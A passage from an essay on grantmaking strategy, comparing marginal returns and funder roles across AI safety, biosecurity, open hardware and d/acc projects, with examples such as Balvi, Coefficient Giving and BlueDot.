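where *a* and *b* measure the importance of the two fields. In this formula, every doubling of a field's budget adds the same benefit. An extra dollar is equally useful in both when a/x = b/y. With $1 billion for AI safety and $150 million for biosecurity, *a* has to be about 6.7 times *b*. A donor who thinks AI safety is only three times as important should give the next dollar to biosecurity.

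The same formula favors open hardware even more. If Buterin's $45 million lasts five years, it provides $9 million a year. An extra dollar would then do more good in AI safety only if that field were over 110 times as important as open hardware. But the formula makes any field with little funding look attractive, even one that deserves little. A donor should first check that a capable team exists and that somebody would use its chip.

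Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, so another $10 million might change little this year. Its chief executive thinks that many of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped create an organization. A small funder that knows good chip designers could do the same in a field where Coefficient Giving has fewer contacts.

### Which gaps are left

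Balvi's original advantages have shrunk. It could move quickly in 2022 because one person made the decisions, but other funders can now move quickly too. Coefficient Giving approved the grant to Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, and BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. An engineer who wants $50,000 to test a virus sensor now has several places to apply. One who needs $20 million for a detection network will probably do better with Coefficient Giving or the OpenAI Foundation than with Balvi.

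D/acc funders still have a clear role where their aims differ from those of mainstream funders, such as in long Covid and chips that outsiders can inspect. Foresight's grants for brain emulation and locally owned computing also fill gaps, although it is less certain that these are worth filling.

Funders of defensive technology can also provide a second opinion. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and part of Lightcone Commons, a new group that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Suppose each donor turns down 30% of good projects. If two donors judge independently, both will reject only 9% of them. If the second asks the same advisers as the first, the figure could stay close to 30%. Buterin has a different source of money, different advisers and different blind spots.

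More money won't fill every gap. In November 2026 BlueDot listed ten projects, all in biosecurity, that it wanted someone to take on with its seed grants of up to $200,000. For projects like these, a d/acc conference that introduces an engineer to a virologist could help more than another fund.

A smaller donor can also pay to make work funded by a larger one open. Suppose Alice's company gets $8 million from a mainstream donor to develop a cheap respirator, and she expects to earn an extra $1 million by keeping the design secret. A d/acc funder could offer her $1 million to publish it and let anyone manufacture it. The large donor would still have paid for most of the work, but factories in other countries could make the respirator without Alice's permission.
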